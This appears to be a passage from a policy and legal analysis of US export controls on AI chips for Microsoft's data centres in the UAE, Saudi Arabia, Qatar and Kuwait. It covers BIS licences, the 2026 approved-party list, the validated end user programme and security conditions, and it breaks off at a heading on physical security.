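Sources disagree on whether Microsoft is a partner in Stargate UAE. Middle East Eye describes the largest data centre under construction in the UAE as a joint venture between G42, Microsoft and OpenAI. But The Straits Times names OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco as the American partners, not Microsoft, and Techzine reports that Microsoft's $15.2 billion UAE investment excludes Stargate UAE. Microsoft has an indirect interest through its stake in G42, but the licences described here are for Microsoft's own data centres.

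Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the developer, G42's Khazna Data Centers, had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. The site is now entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before a data centre goes into service, so the 200 megawatts are built but not yet running. The announcement doesn't include the number of chips, if any, inside the buildings.

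At 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, 200 megawatts could supply about 94,000 GB300s. The next table compares Microsoft's 81,900 A100-equivalents with the computing power that 200 megawatts and the full gigawatt could support, assuming that GB300s use all the power.

| Stargate UAE | GB300 GPUs | Microsoft's total as a share, by TPP | Microsoft's total as a share, by 16-bit throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | About 94,000 | 7 per cent | 11 per cent |
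| Full 1 GW | About 472,000 | 1.4 per cent | 2.2 per cent |

These shares are rough because the operator may install newer chips that do more work per watt, which would make Microsoft's share smaller, or keep some power in reserve, which would make it larger. By the same calculation, the May agreement's annual allowance of 500,000 chips would need about 1.06 gigawatts if all of them were GB300s, which is more than Stargate UAE could hold.

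The rest of the campus is less certain. Officials originally planned a single site of 10 square miles, but after the Iranian attacks they began to consider a network of data centres across the country, according to the Reuters sources in The Straits Times. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed its supposed location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

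The sources expected the first phase to go ahead with extra protection, such as missile and drone interceptors and blast-resistant concrete. Officials were considering putting some later facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Splitting up the campus would give operators more sites to secure without reducing the number of chips the UAE wants.

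Large American projects are bigger still. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centres, describes a site under construction in 2026. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI projects that the site will have the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s in the last quarter of 2028, roughly 200 times Microsoft's UAE total. The exact ratio depends on how Epoch AI converts newer chips into H100s. It also compares a projection for 2028 with licences from 2025 and earlier, and Microsoft may have many more chips in the UAE by 2028.

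Microsoft's licences were also modest by the standards of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The 81,900 A100-equivalents amount to about 409 million TPP if Microsoft converted by TPP, or about 560 million if it used 16-bit throughput. Either total would have fitted under the standard country cap of 790 million through 2027, though other companies sending chips to the UAE would have had to share that cap. The 500,000 chips a year in the May agreement would come to 30 billion TPP in a single year if they were GB300s, about 38 times the cap.

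### Deliveries and further licences

A licence sets the most that a company may ship. Delivery can take months, and a server that has arrived does no work until a building can power and cool it. A GB300 rack is harder to place than an older server because it is fully liquid-cooled and accounts for about 150 kilowatts of a site's power. Microsoft's disclosures distinguish these stages only in part:

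| Chips in the UAE | Licensed | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Biden-era licences | At least 21,500 A100-equivalents | 21,500 by November 2025 | Some in use; share not public |
| Under the September 2025 licences | 60,400 A100-equivalents | Not public | Not public |
| Under any later licences | None announced | Not public | Not public |
| Without a licence, since July 2026 | Not needed | Not public | Not public |

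The figure in the first row is a minimum because Microsoft reported what it had accumulated under its licences, and it may have had permission for more. In November 2025, Techzine reported that the GB300s would arrive over the following months and go into Microsoft's own data centres. If they arrived on that schedule, many were probably in the UAE before the war began, but Microsoft has not confirmed a delivery date or quantity.

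In a September 2026 interview, according to Geo News, Smith told Reuters that Microsoft was on "an aggressive spending schedule", but he gave no chip figures. The same report described access to advanced chips as a continuing challenge for the Gulf. Spending is a poor guide to chip deliveries because a company can pay for land, buildings and power connections long before the servers arrive.

Microsoft expected to need more licences, and Techzine reported that the company hoped to obtain them within 12 months, by about November 2026. Its budget also suggests that it planned to buy more chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large cloud company pays about $2.31 an hour to own and run each GB300 GPU, including power and financing. At that rate, the GPUs in the September licences would cost roughly $400 million to $600 million from 2026 to 2029. Microsoft planned more than $5.5 billion of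 capital spending in the UAE over the same period. Much of that will go on buildings and ordinary cloud equipment, but the rest could cover several times as many AI chips as the licences allowed.

Microsoft has announced no further UAE licences since then. The July rule removed the need for them about eight months into that 12-month period, so the lack of new licences doesn't show that its expansion has stalled. Any GPUs that Microsoft has sent to its own UAE data centres under that rule would be in addition to the 81,900 and would not appear in any licence figure.

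## Shipping chips to approved parties in the UAE without a licence

Microsoft has been able to send AI chips to its own UAE data centres without a licence since 10 July 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. BIS posted the rule for public inspection that morning and formally published it on 14 July. The statute behind US export controls exempts such rules from the usual requirement to publish a draft and invite comments. Companies therefore had no formal chance to query the wording before the rule took effect, and some of it is unclear.

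BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5 and created a list of approved parties in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Leaving the two D groups mainly helps companies that ship goods other than chips. BIS's example in the Federal Register is a drone subject to missile-technology controls. A manufacturer could not previously take the drone to a UAE defence show under the exception for temporary exports, but now can if it meets the conditions. BIS kept the licence requirements for such goods but made more exceptions available to exporters.

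### The two permissions on the list

An approved party may have permission to receive goods under the licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), to receive advanced computing items without a licence, or both.

STA lets exporters send many sensitive goods to trusted countries without applying to BIS each time. For the UAE, it covers some military items, certain commercial satellites and spacecraft, and equipment for uses such as oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes it as among the most important exceptions in the EAR, but not a blanket authorisation. The exporter must confirm that the goods, their use and everyone involved qualify, and must also meet conditions on certification, notification and record-keeping. A:5 membership normally makes STA available to recipients across a country,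 but in the UAE the ultimate consignee and all end users must be on the list with STA among their permissions.

BIS excluded chip shipments to approved parties from the licence requirement itself, so exporters do not need a licence exception for them and do not have to meet STA's conditions or the general limits on exceptions.

In the July rule, BIS also set no limit on how many chips an approved party may receive. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the UAE's total computing power, and each of Microsoft's earlier licences covered a specified quantity.

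| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a licence | STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS promises favourable review of licence applications | No | Not applicable |
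| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No | No | Not applicable |

If Microsoft and Core42, G42's cloud business, were equipping neighbouring data halls, a supplier could ship GB300 servers to both without a licence. But it could use the STA exception to send thermal imaging cameras only to Microsoft. To send the cameras to Core42, it would need another exception or a licence.

The difference also affects investment in the United States. Foreign investors buying into an American company must sometimes notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for security risks, if they would need permission to receive the company's technology. Eligibility for STA can remove that duty. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, expect companies added to the list to have fewer mandatory filings.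 Morgan Lewis takes the narrower view that, among UAE investors, only the government appears to gain. This fits the list better, because G42 and Core42 are not eligible for STA.

### Microsoft's place on the list

Microsoft Corporation is on the list by name, with both permissions. Freifeld's Reuters report could give the opposite impression, because the sentence that gives examples of companies no longer needing chip licences names G42, Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI but not Microsoft. The law firm Baker McKenzie includes Microsoft among its examples of companies eligible for STA. A copy of BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), last checked for updates on 26 August, lists the same ten companies.

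BIS extended the approval of all eight American companies to their subsidiaries but did not name the subsidiaries. A supplier shipping to a local Microsoft company therefore has to establish that the company is a subsidiary. This should be easy for a wholly owned company but would be harder for a joint venture, because the supplement does not define "subsidiary". A new company owned equally by Microsoft and G42, for example, would not obviously be covered by either parent's approval.

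Microsoft holds only a minority stake in G42, so G42 is not a Microsoft subsidiary and depends on its own, narrower entry in the list of approved parties. That entry names one affiliate, G42 Cloud Technology, and does not cover G42's subsidiaries in general. Khazna, the G42 company building the Abu Dhabi campus, is not on the list. This may not matter if Khazna only provides the building, power and cooling while an approved party owns and runs the servers. If Khazna takes delivery of the servers itself, the supplier should ask BIS before shipping.

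### What the exporter has to check

The exporter, which may be Nvidia, a server manufacturer or Microsoft, has to confirm that the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list, each with the right permission. Egan and colleagues warn against checking only the purchaser, which does not need approval.

A shipment qualifies only if all its end users are approved parties. If Microsoft planned to run nine-tenths of the chips in a shipment and hand the rest to a state-owned utility, the whole shipment would not qualify. The exporter could split the order, sending Microsoft's share without a licence and applying for a licence for the utility's. A contract with a UAE ministry would not make the utility an approved party, because BIS excluded government contractors too.

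Exports to approved parties are still subject to the restrictions on users and uses in Part 744 of the EAR. Covington highlights one on AI training, which BIS announced in May 2025. Even when shipping to an approved party such as Microsoft, an exporter may need a licence if it knows that the chips will be used to train a model for a company headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

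An approved party also may not deal with chips that it knows were exported unlawfully. If Microsoft bought used servers from a Dubai dealer and had strong reason to think they had entered the country without a required licence, using or moving them could be a violation.

### Existing licences and new shipments

The July rule does not cancel the licences Microsoft already held. How much they still matter in practice depends on how many of the chips had arrived by 10 July, which Microsoft has not disclosed.

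The licence conditions presumably still apply to chips that arrived earlier, because BIS removed the need for new licences but did not release anyone from old ones. Microsoft may therefore have identical GB300 racks in the same hall under different legal terms, with licence conditions on one that arrived in March but not on one that arrived in August. Running both to the stricter standard would be simpler, and Microsoft's agreements with G42 may require it anyway.

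Microsoft no longer needed the licence for any of the September 2025 quantity that had not shipped by July. A company in Microsoft's position could leave the rest of its licence unused and ship the same servers as an approved party. Egan and colleagues advise companies to reassess pending and planned UAE transactions in light of the new rule.

The change also makes it easier to pass chips on within the UAE. Microsoft could sell old A100s to a ministry, or to G42 while G42's approval lasts, without a new licence, because the July rule covers in-country transfers between approved parties. If the A100s arrived under a Biden-era licence, Microsoft would first have to check whether that licence restricted resale.

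Without a licence application to review, BIS can no longer ask questions, reduce the quantity or add conditions before the chips ship. It has to rely on the vetting it did before approving the company and on whatever it learns after shipment.

BIS expects the wider choice of licence exceptions to reduce applications by about 50 a year, and values the saved paperwork at $950. These figures don't measure the importance of allowing chips to be shipped without a licence, because a single application can cover thousands of GPUs.

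### Whether a cloud customer counts as an end user

Microsoft rents out GPUs through Azure, so whom it can serve with its licence-free chips depends on whether customers count as "end users". If they did, each would have to be an approved party, and Microsoft could use these chips to serve only the UAE government and the other companies on the list. A Dubai bank could not rent them, and neither could Anthropic, which is not on the list, although Microsoft offers Anthropic's models on its GPUs in the UAE.

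The rule does not deal with cloud customers specifically and relies on the EAR's general definition of an end user, who must receive the item as well as use it. A customer who sends a question to a model on Azure uses the chip's computing power but never receives the chip, so on an ordinary reading the end user is Microsoft.

BIS's past practice supports that view. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley thinks the November 2026 rule narrows this position without entirely overturning it. Before that rule, BIS already required a licence to send chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. If renting a chip had made the customer the chip's end user, that requirement would have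 covered their cloud rentals too, and BIS would have had much less need for a separate remote-access rule.

The commercial argument is also strong. BIS said it wanted to help American companies build data centres in the UAE, and it approved several whose business is renting out computing power. Approval would be of little use to them if they could rent only to one another and to ministries.

Some evidence counts against this reading. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the November rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. BIS may therefore believe that its older rules already covered some of these arrangements.

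Covington, Morgan Lewis, and Egan and colleagues all say in their guidance on the July rule that every end user needs approval, but none discusses whether a cloud customer is an end user. Ordinary Azure customers probably are not, because they share hardware that Microsoft controls. This is less certain for a customer that takes a whole building of GPUs for several years, chooses the equipment and sends its own engineers to run it. Such a customer comes close to receiving the chips, even if Microsoft remains the legal owner, and Microsoft would be wise to ask BIS for a ruling first.

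### Getting onto the list and losing a place on it

A company operating in the UAE applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, a formal answer on how the rules apply to it. It can request the chip permission, STA or both. American companies that BIS left off the list in July can apply the same way. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant.

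A successful applicant may still have to wait, because BIS only then starts adding it to the list, and the rule sets no deadline for finishing. Since the exemption covers parties "listed" in Supplement No. 8, a supplier should not ship based on a letter of approval alone.

BIS says it judges applications for STA case by case, based on national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. It did not set out separate criteria for chips. Squire Patton Boggs observes that most A:5 countries benefit from American trust in their governments, whereas in the UAE the American government vets each company. Because a cabinet secretary makes the decision, an applicant's political standing could matter as much as its ability to comply.

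G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which BIS linked to a demand that they "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It might mean only having an American parent company or headquarters, which G42 could perhaps arrange by restructuring. If it means American ownership, Sheikh Tahnoun would have to give up control.

The deadline is 6 April, the date in the regulation, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. Egan and colleagues give it as 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule's publication.

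BIS's explanation of the rule also differs from the regulation. According to the explanation, the two companies must reapply if they fail to become American, but under the regulation their approval ends automatically on 6 April unless BIS issues a further notice, even if they have become American. G42 would therefore be unwise to assume that restructuring in time is enough.

If the approval lapses, chips already running in G42's data centres could probably stay, because the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, and leaving a server in place is none of these. New chips for G42 would need licences again. Microsoft could keep receiving chips for its own sites, but a joint project in which G42 was the ultimate consignee or an end user would lose the exemption.

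Microsoft's approval has no end date, but it isn't permanent. BIS set no procedure for removing a company and promised no notice. It created the list without a comment period and put it into effect the day it posted the rule, so it could presumably remove a company just as fast. A Microsoft subsidiary would also lose its approval if Microsoft sold it to a company not on the list.

### The route after November 2026

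The November change that left unapproved companies in doubt about 3A090.a chips also raised a question about the legal basis of Microsoft's permission. In July, BIS added the exemption for approved parties to the paragraph on 3A090.b chips. Covington noticed that BIS had not added it to the paragraph on 3A090.a chips, which BIS then amended in November. All the GPU models that Microsoft has disclosed in the UAE are in 3A090.a, so its exemption rested only on BIS's explanation of the July rule and on Supplement No. 8, which refers to both paragraphs.

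That change should not harm Microsoft. If BIS kept the requirement for the UAE, it presumably kept the exemption too. If BIS dropped the requirement with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, no company in the UAE would need a licence on grounds of destination, because the country is in A:5. Microsoft would have a problem only if BIS had kept the requirement but abolished the exemption or the list. BIS mentions no such step in its summary of the November rule, and Morrison Foerster does not list one among the main changes. The route therefore appears intact, although the new limit on supplying computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies also applies to approved parties.

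### BIS's reasons

BIS justified the rule mainly by pointing to the two countries' alliance. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and armed groups such as Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It also said the UAE had played a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. BIS also cited trade and Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion.

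These are reasons to favour the UAE in general, but BIS said less about whether chips will be safe there. It called the UAE a regional leader in export controls and said that a BIS export control officer in the country works with the authorities to monitor sensitive trade, but it gave no figures for inspections or seizures. BIS also acknowledged that smuggling networks might try to exploit the UAE's new status and its excellent transport links, which is a reason to be careful about a country-wide exemption. Squire Patton Boggs adds that the UAE belongs to none of the four main international export control regimes, which makes its place in A:5 unusual.

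Restricting the chip exemption to named parties is a reasonable response to that weakness, because a large cloud company with a US business to protect is easier to hold to account than an unknown trading firm in a free zone. But BIS did not publish its assessment of any of the ten companies, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the vetting was.

### The dispute over MGX

In the rule, BIS said it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, for exports of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. It did not put MGX on the list, and it gave no reason for singling the company out.

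MGX had used a cryptocurrency linked to President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the family, issues the currency, USD1. It is a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a constant value, in this case one dollar. Stablecoin issuers typically invest the dollars buyers pay and keep the interest, so a $2 billion purchase can earn the issuer a good deal of money while the tokens stay in circulation.

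Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, criticized the promise and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible risks to national security. Her objection is strong because Lutnick's department made a public commitment to MGX, which had recently done business with a firm tied to the president's family. The general case for the UAE does not explain the commitment, because it applies equally to other Emirati companies that received no such promise. MGX could also have sought approval through the new application process.

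The government's best defence is that the promise is limited. Morgan Lewis emphasises that MGX still needs a licence for each transaction unless another authorisation applies. BIS can therefore attach conditions or refuse. The sequence of events also does not prove that the Binance investment influenced the rule. MGX is a large AI investor, and the administration might have wanted to help it anyway.

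The promise matters most if MGX intends to receive or operate chips itself. If MGX only paid for servers that Microsoft received and ran, it would be the purchaser, and the exemption does not require the purchaser to be approved. BIS does not publish individual licences, so the public may never learn how many chips MGX obtains this way or on what conditions.

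## Getting chips into Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

Microsoft is on the UAE list but has no equivalent status in Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait, so it or a supplier must obtain an export licence before sending AI chips to its data centres there.

### Who applies and what BIS needs to know

Who may apply for a licence depends on where the servers are shipped from. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the section of the EAR on applications, only a person in the United States can apply to export from the United States. The applicant is normally the American company that controls the shipment. For servers leaving Texas, that could be Microsoft or the manufacturer. A foreign company can apply for a re-export, such as a shipment from Taiwan to Saudi Arabia. A Gulf buyer like Humain cannot apply in its own name to export from Texas, but it can authorise an agent in the United States to apply.

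The applicant files online and must give the name and address of every party to the transaction, including the purchaser, the ultimate consignee, the end user and any intermediate consignee, such as a freight company that takes possession of the servers on the way. If it is unclear whether someone counts as a party, the applicant should name them anyway and explain their role.

These categories were made for ordinary trade in goods and don't fit data centres well. One company may own the building, another may run it, a third may own the chips and hundreds more may rent them. If Microsoft leased a hall in Doha from Meeza and ran its own servers there, it should disclose Meeza's role, because a licence is void if the applicant omitted facts it had to disclose. BIS can also ask for more information than the EAR specify, including documents signed by the purchaser or the consignee.

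One application can cover many shipments. The applicant makes a reasonable estimate of everything it will ship while the licence is valid, and BIS will generally allow a longer period for a project that lasts several years. The company can apply for its next licence before the current one expires, but it can't apply for goods already aboard a ship or plane. Shipping the racks before the licence is granted would be a violation.

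The company must also promptly report any material change to the facts in its application, even after BIS has granted the licence and some of the servers have arrived. If Microsoft obtained a licence for a cluster serving ordinary Azure customers and then dedicated the whole cluster to one Saudi ministry, it would probably have to tell BIS.

### How BIS decides, and how long it takes

BIS can refer an application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Under Part 750 of the EAR, a department that disagrees with the proposed decision can take the case to a higher committee and eventually to the president. One department's objection can therefore delay an application without necessarily blocking it.

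Part 750 also gives the government 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. But the 90 days exclude time the applicant spends answering questions and time US officials spend checking the end user abroad or seeking assurances from the host government. All three delays are likely for a large AI cluster in a country where BIS has approved few such clusters, so 90 days is a poor basis for a construction schedule.

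The review policy for the three countries is in § 742.6 of the EAR. BIS amended that section in November 2026, so an applicant should read the current text, not a summary from 2025. The policy is easy to confuse with two others that BIS announced for chips in 2026, neither of which covers an ordinary shipment to Microsoft in Riyadh or Doha. In January, BIS moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November, it promised case-by-case review of licences for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

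An applicant can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether it is likely to grant a licence. The opinion doesn't bind BIS, but it could be worth having before Microsoft commits money to a building designed for liquid-cooled racks.

The few known Gulf cases took longer than 90 days, measured from the political agreements behind them. Microsoft got its UAE licences about four months after President Trump's visit in May 2025, and G42 and Humain waited six months. The application dates are not public, so some of that time may have passed before BIS had a complete application, but six months is still a safer assumption than three.

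### The validated end user programme for data centres

In October 2024, BIS issued a rule extending its validated end user (VEU) programme, which until then had covered companies in China and India, to data centres elsewhere (Federal Register, 2024). Under the programme, the US government vets a data centre and its operator once, and exporters can then send eligible equipment there without a separate licence each time.

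The 2024 version was open to data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except those in D:5. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait all qualified. The exporter or the data centre's operator could apply, and had to describe:

- the operator's ownership, and its ties to governments, armed forces and companies on US restricted lists;
- each site's address, the equipment it needed and the reasons for needing it;
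- current and potential customers, unless the law prevented disclosure; and
- security, staff access, suppliers and export compliance.

This list is also useful to a company applying for an ordinary licence, because it is the most detailed public account of what BIS wants to know about a foreign data centre.

The host government also had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be safe and secure, so Microsoft could not have completed the process for a Saudi site alone. A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then had to agree unanimously to approve a data centre, but needed only a majority to remove one, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. A single sceptical department could therefore block a VEU application, which gave it more power than it had over an ordinary licence.

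An approved operator had to report to BIS twice a year on its chips, how it was using them and who its customers were. It could move chips only between its own approved sites within the country and needed separate permission to send them abroad. If BIS later dropped the licence requirement for the operator's chips, the conditions attached to them would no longer apply. An operator that the committee turned down could still apply for licences.

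It is uncertain whether the VEU programme survived November 2026. BIS's January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) revised it, and by summer 2026 the regulations included further guidelines for data centres. Under these guidelines, which CustomsMobile still showed in late August, an operator had to prove that it had eliminated certain dependencies from its supply chain for advanced chips. In November BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and amended Part 748, which contains the VEU programme. The programme doesn't appear in BIS's summary of the changes or in Morrison Foerster's list of the main ones.

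The programme most likely survives in something close to its 2024 form. BIS created it in a separate rule three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so undoing the later rule would reverse that rule's changes to the programme without abolishing it. But BIS could have used the November rule to remove the data-centre part altogether, so a company should check § 748.15 before relying on the programme.

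BIS publishes the names of validated end users, so a Gulf site's approval under that programme would be easier to find than a licence. On the day in October 2024 when BIS opened the programme to data centres, the list contained only sites in China and India. It is unconfirmed whether any Gulf site has joined since. Microsoft described its UAE permissions as licences, and the Commerce Department did not mention the programme when it announced approvals for G42 and Humain. BIS expected the 2024 rule to produce only ten applications.

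### The authorisations for G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025 the US government approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a government-backed Saudi AI company. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the quantity as "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that this figure applied to each company, for a total of up to 70,000. "Equivalent" allows for other models, so the number of chips could differ.

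If the figure counts individual GPUs, each company's share is about five to seven times what Microsoft received for the UAE two months earlier, but it is small compared with the Gulf's plans. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. G42's share is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the May 2025 agreement envisaged for it.

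The approvals depend on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements on the day of the announcement, so chips may have had to wait until they settled the details.

The Middle East Institute sees the approvals as a blueprint that other Gulf states could follow, but it also complains that the conditions are unpublished and that nobody has defined how long delivery should take after approval. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a company like Qatar's Qai can see that BIS approved 35,000 chips for Humain but not what Humain had to promise. The institute recommends publishing the requirements, which would help applicants plan and let outsiders judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

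It is unclear how many of the chips have arrived. G42 can receive chips in the UAE without a licence from July 2026 until 6 April 2027, so any unused part of its 35,000-chip approval matters less, but Humain still needs a licence for every chip.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has the strongest political backing of the three countries. The Commerce Department linked Humain's approval to a "landmark" US-Saudi AI partnership agreement, and promised to keep supporting exports of American AI technology to Saudi Arabia. The agreement did not remove the licence requirement, but it should make officials more willing to approve applications.

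Humain will need many more approvals. On the day of the announcement, it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Business Recorder. Its licence covers 35,000, less than 6 per cent of that. The newspaper valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion, so 600,000 at the same price would cost around $17 billion. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. Using SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, 35,000 GB300s would use about 15 per cent of the data centre's power.

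None of this gives Microsoft permission to ship. Humain's approval is for Humain, and Microsoft has not disclosed an AI chip licence for its own Saudi region. What their cooperation requires depends on whose servers they use:

- If Microsoft runs Humain's Allam model on restricted chips in its own data centres, Microsoft's chips need a licence.
- If Humain runs Microsoft software on its own servers, the chips must come under Humain's licence, and Humain has to meet the conditions.

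Microsoft's decision not to invest in Humain does not change these requirements, but it leaves Microsoft with less influence over Humain than it has over G42. If BIS wanted Microsoft to vouch for how Humain used its chips, Microsoft would have to negotiate that in a contract with Humain.

### Qatar

Microsoft's Qatari region opened in 2022, a year before the United States extended its licence requirement for AI chips to the country. Any A100s that Microsoft installed at the opening would not have needed a licence under that requirement, but later additions or replacements would. Microsoft has not disclosed whether the region contains restricted chips.

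Qatar signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, joining a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI and chips. The declaration is political, and BIS has kept Qatar in Country Group D:4, so exporters still need licences. In its November 2025 statement, the Commerce Department promised support for exports to "other allies and partners" but did not name Qatar.

Geo News reported no details of chips or data centres in Microsoft's work with Qai. If the work is only software and advice, it may not need a chip licence. If Qai buys its own GPUs, it will need an approval like Humain's, which Microsoft's long presence in Qatar would not provide.

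### Kuwait

Neither Microsoft nor anyone else has a confirmed AI chip licence for Kuwait. Microsoft's headline on its planned Kuwaiti region doesn't mention chips, and the Commerce Department's statement doesn't name Kuwait.

This is weak evidence that no licence exists. The government keeps information about licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary or the head of BIS approves its release, and companies don't have to announce their licences. But Microsoft has little reason to hurry in Kuwait. If it applied before choosing a site and settling a construction schedule, it would be requesting chips years before it could use them.

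### A worked example in Saudi Arabia

Suppose Microsoft wants to install 50 racks of GB300s in Saudi Arabia East. The racks contain 3,600 GPUs and need about 7.6 megawatts. Microsoft will own and run the servers, which will come from Texas. It applies for an export licence on 4 January 2027.

1. **Preparing the application.** Microsoft classifies the servers, calculates their TPP and names everyone involved. It should list all three Saudi sites if it might use more than one. The application could stall here if Microsoft has not decided whether Humain will have its own part of the cluster, because that could add an end user.
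2. **Review.** If the 90-day clock never stops, the government must settle the case or refer it to the president by 4 April. If the review takes as long as Humain's wait, the decision comes in July. Questions about customers and a request for Saudi assurances are the likeliest causes of delay.
3. **Decision.** BIS can approve the whole application, approve part of it, refuse it or return it without a decision. Approval for 20 racks would leave Microsoft with a half-empty hall, so it could ask BIS to treat the application as all or nothing. That protects the design but risks a refusal where BIS might have allowed a smaller cluster.
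4. **Meeting the conditions.** BIS may require extra security or reporting before shipment. Changes to software and procedures might take weeks, while changes to the building could take months.
5. **Shipping.** Microsoft needs a place in the manufacturer's queue and a safe route into the Eastern Province during the war. If it misses the licence's expiry date, it needs a new licence or an extension.
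6. **First use.** Engineers connect the power, cooling and network, then test the racks. Microsoft must screen customers before it lets them use the chips, and report any material change from what it told BIS.

The cluster might be running in the second half of 2027 if the review goes smoothly and the building is finished. A long negotiation over conditions could push that into 2028. Microsoft can shorten the wait by building while BIS reviews the application, but it then risks spending money on a hall for chips it may not get. An ordinary cloud region can open in the meantime.

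### How the licence route compares with the UAE

| | Licence for Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait | VEU approval for a data centre, if still available | Approved-party route in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS, with Defense, Energy and State able to object | A committee of the same departments, unanimously | BIS has already approved Microsoft |
| What it covers | Specified shipments to named parties | Eligible equipment for specific data centres | AI chips for Microsoft's own use anywhere in the UAE |
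| Host government | Washington may ask for assurances | Must give assurances | No role in each shipment |
| Wait before a new order ships | Probably several months | No Gulf precedent confirmed | None for BIS's permission |
| Main risk | Refusal, a smaller quantity or costly conditions | The programme may no longer exist | BIS could remove Microsoft from the list |

The UAE route is faster and more flexible. If demand in Abu Dhabi doubles, Microsoft can order more GPUs without asking BIS, while in Riyadh it would need a new licence for anything above the approved quantity. Microsoft therefore has good reason to place chips in the UAE when they could serve customers anywhere, and to seek licences elsewhere mainly for customers whose data must stay in their own country. Saudi and Qatari ministries are the obvious candidates, but their work may involve sensitive uses that BIS will want to examine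 closely.

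## Security conditions on the data centre and its operator

BIS has published no rules on guards, cybersecurity or staff for the chips that Microsoft brings into the UAE without a licence. Its July 2026 Federal Register rule limits who may receive and use those chips but sets no standards for the data centre. Legally binding security duties therefore come mainly from licence conditions, which probably still cover Microsoft's older UAE chips and would cover any it sends to Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait.

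Licence texts are generally confidential, so the public record is uneven:

| Arrangement | Public information on security conditions | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Biden-era UAE licences | "Strong" conditions on cybersecurity, national security and technology | Microsoft only |
| Microsoft's September 2025 licences | "Updated and stringent" safeguards | Microsoft only |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain | "Rigorous" security and reporting requirements, not listed | Commerce Department |
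| VEU programme for data centres | Detailed conditions | BIS |
| Approved-party route in the UAE | No conditions on site security | BIS |
| IGAA between Microsoft and G42 | Subject headings only | Mainly Microsoft |

The fullest published conditions are in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. BIS issued them as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, so it probably removed them in November with most of that rule. Perhaps no operator ever had to meet them. According to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, the compliance date for the main security paragraphs was January 2026, a year after publication. By then BIS had been declining to enforce the rule for eight months.

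The guidelines are the best available indication of what BIS might require in a Gulf licence, because it wrote them for the same kind of equipment. This is an inference, and Microsoft's actual conditions may be stricter or looser. BIS specified few tests, so most of the audit methods below are ones that a competent auditor could use.

### Physical security

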